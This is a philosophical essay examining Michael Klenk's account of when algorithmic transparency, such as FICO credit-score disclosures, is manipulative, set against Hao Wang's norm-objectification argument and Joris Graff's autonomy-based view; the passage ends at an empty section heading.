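# Michael Klenk on Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation

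## Hao Wang's claim that transparency manipulates, and Klenk's objections to its basis

In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation* (2023), the Delft philosopher Michael Klenk argues that telling people how an algorithm works can manipulate them. This happens when whoever explains the algorithm chooses how to explain it for the effect on those people rather than to show them reasons.

Klenk defines algorithmic transparency as making visible the factors that influence an algorithm's output. A disclosure is a single act of algorithmic transparency, such as a text, video or notice that explains a credit score to borrowers. The usual justification for transparency is that people who know how an algorithm reaches its decisions can monitor, check and criticise it, and intervene. European data protection law gives individuals a right to an account of the "logic" behind automated decisions about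 them, and *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* also explains such rules as a way to let citizens scrutinise and challenge systems they could not otherwise see into. The Federation of American Scientists' *Algorithmic Transparency Requirements for Lending Platforms Using Automated Decision Systems* applies this reasoning to loans, since applicants may never understand why a lending platform turned them down if it keeps its model secret.

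Critics doubted this ideal before Klenk and Wang's dispute. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford questioned whether seeing a system is enough to know how it works and to govern it. Klenk reports that other critics suspected companies would use transparency for ethics washing, a show of good conduct that serves their own interests. Hao Wang of the University of Amsterdam went further and claimed that even accurate, informative disclosure can manipulate people.

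### Wang's argument from the FICO score

Wang's example in *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022) is the FICO score, a number generally from 300 to 850 that lenders use to judge a borrower's credit risk. Over 90% of US lenders use the FICO algorithm, according to Klenk, and anyone can find out which categories of data go into it, where the data come from and which data points count. This openness makes the example useful to Wang, whose argument does not depend on a lie or a secret formula.

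The published criteria first become norms. Borrowers who learn that payment history affects their scores have a reason to pay bills promptly, and from the full list of criteria they can work out what the ideal borrower looks like and try to match it. At first they are only responding to an incentive, but Wang thinks that over time they come to treat the algorithm's standards as natural and necessary, a process he calls norm objectification. Disclosure contributes to this because it presents the standards alongside a scientific account of the algorithm that seems to justify them. In its consumer brochure, for example, FICO says that its scores "objectively evaluate" credit risk and make lending "faster and fairer", and it rates a score of 800 or more "Exceptional".

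Borrowers who see the score in this light stop considering alternatives or the possibility that the scoring is arbitrary or discriminatory. They follow the norms out of conviction, with little critical thought, and lenders profit because these borrowers have disciplined themselves to repay reliably. In Klenk's summary of Wang, lenders can even charge them higher interest at a lower risk of default. This is hard to reconcile with the brochure, in which FICO describes lenders who keep their lowest rates for people with high scores. But Wang's argument only requires that lenders gain from borrowers who rarely default.

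All of this can happen while every published sentence is true, so correcting errors in the disclosure would not help, and publishing more of the same might make things worse. Still, in a 2023 reply to Ulrik Franke, who had asked how much anyone should care about such manipulation, Wang calls for as much disclosure as possible and more attention to the power of the people who disclose.

Klenk sets aside how often norm objectification occurs, which is an open question, and whether lenders intend it. Some evidence counts against a strong version of the claim. The Society Pages, a sociology site, summarises research on credit scores in insurance, where policymakers objected to the scores when the results clashed with their own ideas of good and bad behaviour, and tried to write in exceptions for "extraordinary life circumstances" such as the death of a spouse or child. So people can know about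 a scoring system and still contest it. However, policymakers are better placed to do that than borrowers are, and they appealed to moral standards they already held. A criterion that agrees with those standards, such as paying on time, might well go unchallenged, but then it is doubtful that the disclosure produced the norm.

Wang takes his account of manipulation from the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write that manipulators exploit a person's cognitive or emotional weaknesses to steer that person's decisions towards the manipulators' own ends. Klenk calls this the vulnerability view. Wang adds that the danger arises where power is unequal, as in commerce and politics, because the operators of an algorithm can then use norm objectification to their own advantage. He does not define a vulnerability or explain how norm objectification exploits one.

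Wang also leaves out the central condition of the account he borrows from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum. Klenk points out that, for them, the only necessary condition of manipulation is that the influence is hidden from its target, which he calls the covertness criterion. They treat exploiting weaknesses only as the means by which a hidden influence works. Wang never mentions the criterion and may even reject it, since he writes approvingly of the idea that power can manipulate people through the transparency of "truth".

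Wang might have done better to argue that the influence is hidden. Klenk's 2021 paper *(Online) Manipulation* explains more fully what Susser and his co-authors mean by "hidden". On their account, the target is not conscious of the influence and could not easily become conscious of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. A borrower can read every word of a list of scoring factors without noticing that the list has changed his idea of a responsible person, though it is less clear whether he could easily notice if he tried. Wang's argument, however, rests only on exploited weakness.

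### Does norm objectification exploit a weakness?

Klenk finds an ambiguity in Wang's text. Wang writes in one place that transparency can "lead to" manipulation, and in another that transparency is itself potentially manipulative. Klenk argues that the vulnerability view supports neither claim.

Klenk considers whether norm objectification is itself the exploitation of a vulnerability. He notes that people everywhere follow norms and regularly treat them as objective, a tendency that probably evolved and often serves them well. He does not conclude from this that the tendency is good, but he argues that if a universal trait like this is a vulnerability, Wang needs to explain why other universal traits, such as the disposition to help others, are not. Susser and his co-authors recognise vulnerabilities that all people share, but Klenk reads their theory of manipulation as concerned with those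 that vary from person to person, such as poverty or personal history.

Wang could accept the comparison. The disposition to help others is a vulnerability when a bogus charity collector is at the door, because the collector can exploit it even if it is not a defect. On this reply, any trait can be a vulnerability in relation to someone who can exploit it. But "vulnerability" would then cover nearly everything that makes people open to influence, including the trust that lets a pupil learn from a teacher, so Wang would need another way to distinguish manipulation from teaching.

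Klenk also asks why power should matter. People who treat norms as objective may believe falsehoods, understand their situation poorly and misread the reasons for what they do. They suffer these harms whether or not anyone has power over them, so the unequal power that Wang insists on throughout cannot be what makes norm objectification a weakness. Wang could have answered this objection too. A weakness harms a person whoever else is involved, but exploitation also requires an exploiter, and a lender with a scoring system can profit from uncritical habits in a way that a neighbour usually cannot. Unequal power would then explain the exploitation, while the weakness would need a different explanation. This answer fits Wang's remarks about operators who steer people for their own benefit, but he does not spell it out.

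### The harm argument

Norm objectification might instead cause exploitation without itself being exploitation. Klenk considers a case in which transparency works as its defenders hope. The disclosure about the FICO score is accurate, and borrowers pay their bills on time, think everyone should, and correctly believe that the algorithm takes this into account. The scoring system may still be unfair, perhaps precisely because it reflects and perpetuates inequalities of power. But the scoring system would then be causing the harm, which would not support Wang's claim about transparency.

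One might object that disclosure makes an unfair system last longer than it should, because borrowers who take it to be neutral will not challenge it. Klenk replies that failing to free people from a bad system is different from harming them. He understands harm narrowly, as having less on some relevant dimension than in the status quo. The unfair system existed before the disclosure, so its persistence does not leave borrowers worse off. If reform never comes, they miss a benefit but are not harmed. Since exploiting someone's vulnerabilities plausibly involves harming them, Klenk's argument implies that the disclosure does not exploit borrowers.

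Whether the disclosure harms the borrower depends on the baseline. Suppose the unfair system costs him $100 a year, and public anger would have ended it after five years without the disclosure, but with the disclosure it lasts for twenty. The disclosure costs him nothing compared with the status quo, since he keeps losing $100 a year as before, but it costs him $1,500 over the fifteen extra years compared with what would have happened without it. The second comparison seems to be the right one in similar cases. For example, a landlord who talks a tenant out of contesting an unlawful rent harms the tenant, even though the rent stays the same.

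Klenk mentions a wider notion of harm, on which anything that fails to improve the status quo is harmful, and rightly rejects it as implausible. But the landlord does harm by a much narrower measure, the comparison with a world without disclosure. A passer-by who never speaks to the tenant also fails to improve the tenant's position, but does no harm by this measure, because the tenant would have paid the same rent if the passer-by had stayed at home. Klenk's reason for rejecting the wider notion is therefore not a reason to reject the narrower one.

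Klenk's better reply, made in a note, is that his argument holds whatever one thinks about harm, because there is no empirical evidence that people would be better off without transparency. Nobody has established that norm objectification prolongs unfair systems, and such systems presumably do not need transparency to survive. He finds it "hardly conceivable" that saying nothing about an unfair system would be preferable to informing people about it. Lending gives him some support. People cannot easily organise against lending rules they cannot see, and the Federation of American Scientists warns that when platforms do not disclose their models, it may be unclear whom lenders are soliciting, and lenders may target financially vulnerable people with predatory loans.

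The lack of evidence is a problem for Klenk too. When he writes that transparency does not make matters worse, he is also making a claim about what would have happened otherwise, at least once the baseline is no longer the status quo. Some research suggests that disclosure can have unwelcome effects of its own. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, found that disclosing algorithmic scores to the people they rate can steer those people's behaviour towards the assessment, even when the scores are wrong. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that believing an explanation is available gives people an illusory sense of understanding an algorithm, even if they never read the explanation, and that this can lead them to rely on the algorithm without good grounds. Such reliance is fairly close to the uncritical acceptance Wang describes.

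*Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which a shopper searches through products and a platform decides which ones to feature. If she cannot see the platform's rule for featuring products, she relies on a guess about it to interpret a prominent placement, and the platform cannot change that guess by changing the rule. Once the rule is public, the platform can change it to influence what she infers from a prominent placement, which gives the platform more control over her search.

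These findings make it conceivable that people would sometimes be freer of an algorithm's influence if they knew less about it, which is more than Klenk allows. They don't show that disclosure sustains an unfair system. Bauer and Gill's result is about people learning their own scores, not about publishing the criteria, and a platform's extra control doesn't necessarily leave the shopper worse off.

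FICO's existing disclosure can also be compared with a fuller one, not only with no disclosure. FICO could publish the same criteria with a plain statement of whom the score serves and where it goes wrong. The existing disclosure might leave a borrower better off than no disclosure would, but worse off than this fuller one. Klenk remarks that the relevant comparison class is unclear.

The other premise, that exploitation requires harm, is also doubtful. A boat owner who demands a drowning man's life savings for a rescue leaves him better off than he was in the water, and better off than if no boat had come, yet most people would say that the owner exploited him. When Wang restated his view in 2023, he described manipulation as exploiting vulnerabilities and directing behaviour in ways likely to benefit the manipulator, and did not include a loss to the target.

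Harm need not be financial, either. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) locates the deeper harm of manipulation in its challenge to individual autonomy. Suppose a borrower could imagine other ways of allocating credit before a disclosure but no longer can after it. He is worse off than in the status quo, in a way that is surely relevant. Klenk can't easily deny this, because when he argues that power is irrelevant, he lists false belief and poor understanding among the bad effects of norm objectification. Even by his own narrow measure, then, a disclosure that causes norm objectification does harm. He can still object that nobody has shown how often disclosures cause it, but this is a much more modest objection than his original one.

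### Exploited weakness and hiddenness as tests of manipulation

Even if Wang's argument about harm succeeds, it shows only that disclosure exploits a vulnerability. He also needs the claim that exploiting a vulnerability is enough for manipulation. Klenk observes that nobody, including Susser and his co-authors, has defended that claim. He compares manipulators to police officers, who sometimes use violence to detain a suspect. A bystander who sees violence cannot conclude that the people involved are police. Similarly, even if manipulators often exploit vulnerabilities, doing so may not be a reliable sign of manipulation.

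Exploitation can also be open. Klenk imagines a manager who makes clear to an employee that refusing the manager's inappropriate wishes will have dire professional consequences. The manager exploits the employee's vulnerability but hides nothing, so by the covertness criterion this is not manipulation. The example works best against someone who accepts that criterion. Wang seems not to, and he could in principle call the manager a manipulator. But the manager's threat is a standard example of coercion, so Wang would have to give up the distinction between coercion and manipulation to keep his test.

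In his 2021 paper, Klenk argued against the covertness criterion, the view that manipulation must be hidden, starting from cases of open manipulation. In one, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York, until guilt makes her cancel the trip. In another, from Moti Gorin, an employee openly tempts a rival for promotion, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again. Klenk adds the case of a woman who works in online marketing and sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why she is seeing them, but she still begins to have doubts about not having children.

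A defender of the criterion can reject all three cases by arguing that irresistible pressure is coercion, and that a person who could have resisted saw what was going on and acted on bad reasons. Klenk concedes that his argument shouldn't rest entirely on intuitions about cases, and he turns to what the criterion implies. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum count an influence as manipulation only if it stays hidden. So if a car salesman works on a buyer's pride by asking what the buyer's colleagues would think of the car, and the buyer sees through it, no manipulation has taken place on their view. Klenk thinks that whether the salesman manipulates should depend on what the salesman does, not on whether the buyer is lucky enough to see through it.

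He then argues that the criterion shifts responsibility to victims. If spotting the influence would prevent the manipulation, people who could have spotted it may seem to have had a duty to do so. Policymakers would be tempted to educate the public rather than legislate against manipulators, because education is easier. The argument about duty is not convincing. A fraud also fails when the intended victim sees through it, and nobody infers that the victims of successful frauds have done something wrong. The worry about policy is stronger, and it applies directly to disclosure. If borrowers could undo manipulative transparency just by becoming aware of it, a regulator might only warn borrowers and leave the company's disclosures alone.

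Defenders of the hiddenness criterion could instead say that manipulation is attempted hidden influence, which would make the salesman a manipulator whether or not the buyer catches on. Klenk grants that this revision avoids his conceptual and moral objections. He replies that some proponents of the criterion, including Susser and his co-authors, explicitly reject the revision, and that it weakens the popular case for treating the growth of hidden influence online as a sign of manipulation. Neither reply shows that the revised criterion is false. However, the revised criterion would not support Wang's claim unless he showed that lenders try to hide the influence of their disclosures, which his argument does not address.

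Klenk nevertheless agrees with Wang that algorithmic transparency can manipulate, but he stops looking for a weakness in the borrower. On his indifference view, manipulation depends on whether the discloser chose one means of influence over another in order to reveal reasons.

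## Klenk's alternative: manipulation as indifference to revealing reasons

Klenk defines manipulation as influence that aims at an effect on someone, when the aim to reveal reasons does not explain the influencer's choice of method. Revealing reasons means showing a person what counts for or against a belief, desire, emotion or action.

The definition has two conditions. The influence must be purposeful, which rules out accidents such as the intimidating effect a very tall person may have on others. Purpose alone does not make influence manipulative, since a passenger who shouts to warn a driver also wants an effect. The second condition concerns why the influencer chose one means of influence over another. Klenk's example is a politician who wants votes and puts a picture of "foreign-looking" people in an advertisement. This is manipulation because he chose the picture for its power to stir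 up xenophobia and racial hatred, not because it shows anyone a reason to vote for him. A rival who also wants votes, but prints her spending plans so that voters can judge them, does not manipulate.

Using a picture or appealing to emotion is not in itself manipulative. Klenk explains in *Interpersonal Manipulation* (2021) that a means reveals reasons if it makes a person more likely to do, think or feel what the reasons support because she recognises those reasons. A display of emotion can do this as well as an argument can. People can also manipulate others with sound arguments. Klenk describes a politician who doesn't care about the environment, discovers that voters do, and wins office by giving them good arguments for protecting it. She picked the arguments because they would work, so on his view she manipulates the voters even though they vote on good grounds.

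The view does not require influencers to be selfless. A marketer who puts up a poster explaining the real benefits of a new medicine need not care about the people who read it, as long as the marketer chose the poster's form to show them why they might want the medicine.

### From carelessness to indifference

Klenk first called manipulation "careless" influence. When he introduced the term in 2020, Klenk, in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, warned that he did not mean sloppiness or negligence, only a complete disregard for revealing reasons. A year later, in *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk gave a formal definition. One person aims to manipulate another if and only if he

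- aims for the other to do, think or feel something through some method, and
- disregards whether the method reveals any reasons the other may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Such a manipulator would have used the same method even if it had revealed nothing.

Klenk recalls in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) that the word "careless" caused trouble because it suggested lazy people, while the typical manipulator schemes with great care. He credits his 2022 work with introducing "indifference", although the chapter he cites, *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, mostly describes manipulation as "negligence", the word he had ruled out two years before. He uses all three words for a fairly stable idea. The 2022 chapter compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Unlike a liar, who wants to communicate something false, a bullshitter does not care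 whether what he communicates is true. Likewise, a manipulator need not want people to reason badly, because he only wants the result.

Klenk's definition changed in one respect between 2021 and 2023. In 2021 the manipulator disregards whether the means reveals reasons, whereas in 2023 the manipulator's choice of means is not explained by an aim to reveal reasons. Suppose a designer sincerely hopes that readers will understand a notice but picks the layout because it keeps them on the page. She is not a manipulator under the 2021 definition, since she does not disregard their understanding, but she is under the 2023 definition because her hope played no part in the choice.

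On Klenk's view, manipulation can benefit its target, because whether an influence is manipulative depends on how the influencer chooses the means, not on the goal. In one of his cases, a school cafeteria manager places healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. The manager wants what is good for them, and they have reasons to eat better, but he chooses the placement because it changes what they eat, not because it shows them those reasons. Parents often influence small children in the same way. Klenk counts such influence as manipulation but allows that it may be permissible.

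Ulrik Franke points out that borrowers may benefit from following the norms of a credit scoring system, and Klenk agrees that any account of manipulation applied to such a system must allow for this. Unlike the vulnerability view, his account does not require the borrower to have a weakness. It also does not require the borrower to suffer a loss, so whether disclosure leaves borrowers worse off is irrelevant to whether it manipulates them.

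Other philosophers also think that manipulation falls short of some ideal, but they apply that ideal to the target, while Klenk applies his to the influencer's motivation. For Robert Noggle, a manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that violates what the manipulator himself takes to be the norms for beliefs, desires and emotions. Noggle's theory also depends on what the manipulator intends, but the intention is to produce a fault in someone else. Anne Barnhill adds that manipulation may make people act against their own interests.

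Klenk argues that many manipulators have no such intention. The cafeteria manager wants pupils to eat salad, not to choose their food badly, and the politician with the environmental arguments wants voters to accept a well-supported conclusion. Against Barnhill, Klenk observes that a nudge away from booking a transatlantic flight may serve a person's own aim of living carbon-neutral. These cases persuade only readers who already agree that they involve manipulation. A defender of Noggle could call the politician a hypocrite and deny that she manipulated anyone, because she gave voters only good reasons.

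### Why the organisation chose this form of disclosure

An organisation may publish an account of its algorithm out of moral conviction or because the law requires it. Klenk thinks this motive matters less than the motive for choosing how to be transparent. He imagines an organisation that believes transparency is the right thing to do and has to choose between a text and short instructional videos. Some evidence suggests that videos help people learn. The organisation does not manipulate if it chooses videos because it thinks they will help users see the relevant reasons. But it does manipulate if it chooses them to win favour with users and with scholars interested in transparency, even if it had a good motive for disclosing. By the same logic, a company that discloses only because the law requires it does not manipulate if it chooses its words to help readers see their reasons.

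Klenk lists other motives that might determine the form of a disclosure: the organisation may want to satisfy a regulator, make an impression or change how users behave, or its developers may simply use a feature that came with a software library. The last example does not fit his definition well, because a developer who switches on a ready-made explanation panel may not be trying to affect users at all. In that case the influence is not purposeful, so it cannot be manipulation. The same is true of a notice that a company writes to satisfy a regulator, unless the company also wants it to affect readers.

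An example in Klenk's reply to Franke, *Liberty, Manipulation, and Algorithmic Transparency* (2024), makes the motive clearer. An organisation explains a credit rating algorithm both to meet legal demands and to build trust. The explanation is manipulative if the organisation did not design it to reveal reasons for thinking the system trustworthy. Wanting trust does not in itself make the explanation manipulative. The organisation could seek trust by publishing how often the algorithm misjudges people, which would give readers a basis for trust, or by hiring a narrator with a reassuring voice. If it just picks whichever option raises trust the most, it is indifferent to readers' reasons. Klenk adds that a manipulative explanation may still inform people well.

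An accurate disclosure does not necessarily reveal reasons. Klenk points out that if people have no idea what a credit rating is, truthfully telling them that an algorithm's output determines theirs gives them no reason to act, feel or believe anything. He also cites research in which telling people that an advert was personalised did not significantly change their decisions. Anyone who wants a disclosure to reveal reasons therefore has to consider who will read it and what they already know.

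Klenk then returns to the FICO score. He looks for the manipulation in FICO's purpose in publishing its criteria, whereas Wang looked for it in how borrowers respond to them. FICO may be making a good-faith attempt to tell borrowers what they may want to know, such as how to get a good score or how the system reaches its decisions. But if it only wants people to believe that the algorithm is good, or to behave in a certain way, it manipulates them. Norm objectification becomes a possible result of this manipulation. If FICO chose its explanations for their power to make borrowers like the score, borrowers may well stop imagining other ways to allocate credit, but the disclosure would be manipulative even if they didn't.

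Klenk offers no evidence about FICO's motives, so he establishes only that its disclosure could be manipulative. He also locates the manipulation in the purpose of the transparency, although he has just argued that manipulation depends on the choice of method. Applying his distinction consistently would mean examining each choice in the disclosure separately. For instance, FICO's brochure calls the top scores "Exceptional", where it could have stated how many borrowers with such scores repay their loans. If FICO chose that word to make people want high scores, and not to help them understand what the scores mean, then it manipulates readers by using the word, even if it published the list of criteria to inform them.

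### The narrow reading

The indifference view leaves open whether facts about the audience help to decide if an influence is manipulation. Klenk adopts the narrow reading, on which only facts about the influencer count. Applied to a company that explains a credit score, it gives these results:

| Why the company chose this form | Does it reveal reasons to borrowers? | Manipulation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
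| To reveal reasons | Yes | No |
| To reveal reasons | No, because borrowers cannot follow it | No |
| To make borrowers like the score | Yes, by chance | Yes |
| To make borrowers like the score | No | Yes |

Klenk states the results for the sincere failure and the accidental success, and the other two results follow from his definition. The narrow reading fits his argument that a car salesman isn't cleared of manipulation just because the buyer happens to see through the pitch. By the same reasoning, the company isn't cleared just because a borrower happens to learn something useful.

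He also appeals to deception, since a deceiver can accidentally lead people to believe the truth, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. Suppose a man lies about the time, but his watch is wrong and his statement happens to be true. He has behaved deceitfully, but it would be odd to say that he deceived anyone about the time. Similarly, one might say that the company in the third row behaved manipulatively without accepting that it manipulated its borrowers. Klenk can accommodate this, because in 2022 he distinguished manipulative behaviour from manipulated behaviour and gave a separate account of the latter, in which an injustice explains what the manipulated person does or thinks. The narrow reading is best taken as a claim about how the company behaves.

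Some readers will find Klenk's account too lenient on sincere failures. Suppose a company's lawyers earnestly write forty pages that no borrower can follow. They have been careless in the ordinary sense, but they are not indifferent in Klenk's sense, so they have not manipulated anyone. This leniency has a limit, because the company's beliefs about its readers also matter. If it knows that borrowers will not get past the first page, it can hardly claim that it chose forty pages to reveal reasons to them.

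Klenk's earlier work, *Interpersonal Manipulation*, is stricter, at least as written. It sets two conditions and counts violating either as manipulation. The influencer would have chosen another method if this one had not revealed reasons, and the method would reveal reasons if he used it. Taken literally, the second condition means that anyone who sincerely tries to reveal reasons but fails is manipulating. The narrow reading drops that condition, so the audience's situation can still make manipulation morally worse but no longer determines whether it occurred.

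### Testing mixed motives

People usually have more than one motive for disclosing something. Klenk mentions a manager who wants to reveal reasons to an employee but also wants to do her duty and finish work for the day. He thinks it would be too demanding to require that revealing reasons be her only motive, or even her main one. He tentatively suggests that this motive must be a real cause of her choice of means, so that it would still have guided the choice in a range of other circumstances. The test reflects the idea that a manipulator may have some wish to reveal reasons but gives it up too easily when something else works better.

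Klenk had used similar reasoning in 2021, when he asked whether the designers of the meditation app Headspace would have chosen its "Mindful Moments" messages if the messages had not revealed reasons for being mindful. If they would have chosen them anyway, because they wanted engagement, the messages are manipulative. (His text says that a "no" would make the messages manipulative, but his definition requires a "yes".) *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk 2024) proposes a different test, which compares the actual means of influence with the means that would have been used if the aim had been to reveal reasons. A discrepancy would indicate indifference.

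A constructed example shows how the two tests differ. Suppose a lender tests three formats for explaining its credit score, and treats comprehension as a rough measure of how well each one reveals reasons:

| Format | Readers who understand the score | Readers who trust the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 70% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 80% |
| C | 75% | 85% |

If only A and B are available and the lender chooses B, it gives up 30 percentage points of comprehension to gain 30 points of trust. A lender aiming to reveal reasons would have chosen A, so the choice suggests indifference to revealing them. But the lender might also have chosen B because A was expensive or because it misread the test results.

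If format C is available, the comparison can't distinguish a lender that wants only to explain from one that wants only to be trusted. C is best for both comprehension and trust, so both lenders will choose it. The lender that cares only about trust therefore passes, because it chose the same format it would have chosen if it aimed to reveal reasons.

The counterfactual test distinguishes the two lenders. If only 30% of readers understood C while 85% still trusted the score, the lender that wants to explain would switch to A, which 70% understand, but the lender that wants trust would stay with C. The test works only when comprehension and trust favour different formats. That a lender would have chosen C in many other situations does not show which aim it has, because a lender that wants only trust would choose C whenever it is the most trusted format.

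A lender might give comprehension a weight of 0.6 and trust a weight of 0.4. C then scores 79, A 62 and B 56, so the lender chooses C, and would choose A if C did not exist. If comprehension of C fell while trust stayed at 85%, the lender would switch to A only when comprehension dropped below about 47%. Between 47% and 70%, it would keep using C for the sake of trust, even though A explains the score better. The aim to reveal reasons therefore guides this lender's choice in some circumstances but not in others. Klenk treats manipulation as all or nothing in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, so the test needs a cut-off for how wide the range of circumstances must be, and he does not give one.

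The usual justification for algorithmic transparency doesn't need such a test, because it is based on what information people receive. Borrowers who receive format C get the same information whichever lender sent it. Klenk asks what explains the form of the disclosure, so he can conclude that one lender manipulated its borrowers and another did not, even though both sent the same page.

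## Disputes over motives, breadth and moral importance

### Whose motives count?

Klenk's verdict on a company depends on why it chose the form of its notice, and a company may have no single reason. A lawyer may draft a credit-score notice to meet a legal duty, a designer may lay it out so that borrowers can follow it, and a marketing team may add a cheerful headline to win customers. Philosophers disagree about whether corporations are agents or only collections of people. In a long note, Klenk concedes that theories of manipulation have so far relied on a notion of intention that is contentious when applied to groups.

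In *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (2025), the Utrecht philosopher Joris Graff treats this problem as serious enough to justify looking for the wrong somewhere other than in manipulation. Graff writes mainly about social media feeds. In the central example, a site shows Alice photos of her friends at parties until she becomes dissatisfied with her quiet evenings. It then shows her an advert for a ticket seller, and she buys two concert tickets. The site's algorithm has learned that users like her tend to click on such adverts after seeing such photos. Standard accounts of manipulation require the manipulator to have an intention or attitude, and it is hard to say who had one here.

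The intention might belong to the company, but most theories of group intention reduce it to the intentions of individuals. One could instead ascribe an intention to a company whenever this helps to explain its decisions and public statements. But companies control their statements so closely that the statements are poor evidence, and they also tend to be too general. For example, other philosophers had accused Google of manipulative intent because it advised customers to consider several "monetization models" for their apps. Graff replies that this advice shows nothing about the kind of influence Google wanted to use.

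The company's staff are no easier to accuse. Individual employees may be unable to foresee a harm that the company as a whole could foresee, so each can plausibly deny having intended it. Philosophers also dispute whether algorithms have intentions at all, and Graff thinks that critics of online influence should not base their argument on the claim that they do.

Graff therefore proposes that online influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy and the influencer could refrain from it. This makes the wrong a kind of negligence. If a housing company's carelessness causes a building to collapse on its tenants, the company is at fault whatever it intended. For Graff, autonomy requires that people can act for reasons that really support what they do, and that their choices fit their broader commitments and plans. Graff takes no position on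 whether influence that endangers autonomy is also manipulation.

Graff's main text criticises Robert Noggle, Marcia Baron, and Susser and his co-authors. It doesn't discuss the indifference view, though the reference list includes two of Klenk's papers. The argument still applies to Klenk when he writes about motives. It applies less clearly to the functional reading he offers for groups and machines, on which an influence is purposeful if it has the function of affecting people, whether or not anyone intended it. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk describes a website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel. The function of locking users in explains the design, even if no individual or group had that aim. Similarly, one could ask whether a disclosure takes the form it does because its function is to reveal reasons.

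In *Manipulative Machines*, Pepp, Sterken and colleagues (2022) make the related proposal that behaviour with a certain influence on someone is manipulation only if its tendency to have that influence partly explains why it occurs. Graff tests this on a friend who happens to message Alice about the concert while she is feeling low. The friend would have sent the same message anyway, so he doesn't manipulate her, whereas her feed looks the way it does because such feeds get clicks. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a blog post by the same authors, shows why they need such a condition. In its example, someone triggers in Daniel a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the start of an old relationship. The influence bypasses his rational decision-making, but the authors deny that it is manipulation. Simply dropping the requirement of intention would therefore make far too many people manipulators.

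Pepp and colleagues tentatively favour changing the concept of manipulation to make better sense of machines. Klenk presents his view as an account of what manipulation is, and he defends the narrow reading partly by comparing it with how people talk about deceivers. If the functional reading changes the ordinary concept, it has less support from how people ordinarily talk.

Graff thinks that Pepp and her co-authors are on the right track but objects that it is often impossible to explain the output of a deep neural network. Their proposal doesn't require that much detail. We can know that the company trained the network to increase clicks and time on the site without knowing how it picked a particular photo for Alice. Graff relies on the same fact about its training when arguing that this kind of training takes no account of whether the content gives users reasons.

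A disclosure's function is easier to establish than the intention behind it if the company chose among several versions by a known rule. Suppose a lender tries twenty explanations of its credit score and automatically keeps the one that produces the fewest complaints. An investigator can learn from the test records why that version is in use, even if everyone who worked on the wording hoped to inform borrowers. But if the lender wrote a single version and never tested it, the wording has no obvious function beyond what its writers meant by it, so the investigator has to reconstruct their intentions.

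Inferring the function from the effect alone would be risky. A cancellation button may be hard to find because of a clumsy redesign, not because anyone profits from hiding it. If effects on users determined the function, the verdict would also depend on facts about the audience, which the narrow reading excludes. Function also doesn't settle whose purposes count, since the lawyer's text, the designer's layout and the marketing team's headline may each serve a different purpose. Klenk admits that his test for mixed motives doesn't fully answer this question.

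Graff avoids these difficulties but needs evidence about effects. The article considers one kind of disclosure, Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" feature. In an example from Meta, Facebook's parent company, the feature lists reasons why a user saw an advert for bath bombs, including their interactions with posts about hair care and visits to websites about personal care. Graff thinks such explanations could help people judge whether they have a reason to buy, although the explanations leave out important facts, such as why the advert appeared when it did.

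If the site tells Alice that her activity suggests an interest in more active evenings, and she agrees on reflection, she then acts for a reason. But if this happens often, it may still draw her away from her plan to spend her evenings learning French. On Graff's account, an explanation can therefore help someone respond to reasons and still leave some risk to her autonomy. Whether a credit-score notice creates a comparable risk is an empirical question, about as hard to answer as how often norm objectification occurs.

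### Is the view too broad?

In the conclusion of his 2023 paper, Klenk lists compliance with regulators among the motives that produce manipulative transparency when they "replace or crowd out" the motive to help people understand the algorithm. If a lender copies a regulator's model notice explaining credit scores solely because the regulator will accept it, compliance is its only motive. Yet the notice may be accurate, and tests may show that borrowers understand it. It would be strange to accuse this lender of manipulating its borrowers, but Klenk comes close to doing so.

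Klenk's definition gives a better answer than his list of motives. It requires the influence to be purposeful, and this lender would be just as satisfied if borrowers threw the notice away. The lender does want to influence the regulator, but it gives the regulator a good reason to approve the notice, namely that the notice follows the model, so it manipulates nobody. This answer assumes that the purpose has to be an effect on the person who might be manipulated. Klenk's 2023 wording, influence "aimed at a particular goal", is loose enough for compliance itself to count as the goal.

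The defence fails if the lender also wants to influence what its borrowers do. Suppose the regulator approves three clear notices, and the lender picks one because it leads to the fewest calls to its help line. The aim to reveal reasons doesn't explain that choice. On Klenk's definition, the lender manipulates its borrowers, even if they call less often because they understand their scores better.

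The functional reading might clear the lender, because the regulator wrote all three notices to inform borrowers, and that purpose partly explains what the borrowers read. But then the lender would escape the charge because of someone else's good motive, and Klenk would have to say whether the regulator is one of the influencers.

Everyday requests raise the same difficulty. Klenk's example of purposeful influence in *Rethinking Manipulation* is a person who shouts "Hold the door!" People usually shout this because it is the quickest way to get the door held. They don't consider how best to show a stranger a reason. Klenk could reply that the shout reveals a reason, since it tells the stranger that someone is coming, and that influencers need not choose their means consciously. This reply is plausible, but it makes the aim of revealing reasons very easy to attribute to someone. A company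 could claim the same unspoken aim for almost any notice that contains useful information.

Klenk regards some of this breadth as an advantage. The indifference view covers unwitting manipulation, for example by social media users who choose a cruder or more controversial picture because the competition for attention rewards it. But at the end of *Rethinking Manipulation* he admits that it remains a key challenge to identify manipulative behaviour without classifying generative AI systems as manipulative too broadly. He is discussing generative AI there, not disclosures, but the difficulty has the same source in both cases, because a company, like an AI system, can lack the aim to reveal reasons without doing anything that people would ordinarily call manipulation.

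He could also accept that the lender with the help line manipulates its borrowers but deny that it does anything wrong. Whether this is a good defence depends on what, if anything, is wrong with manipulative transparency.

### Does manipulative transparency matter morally?

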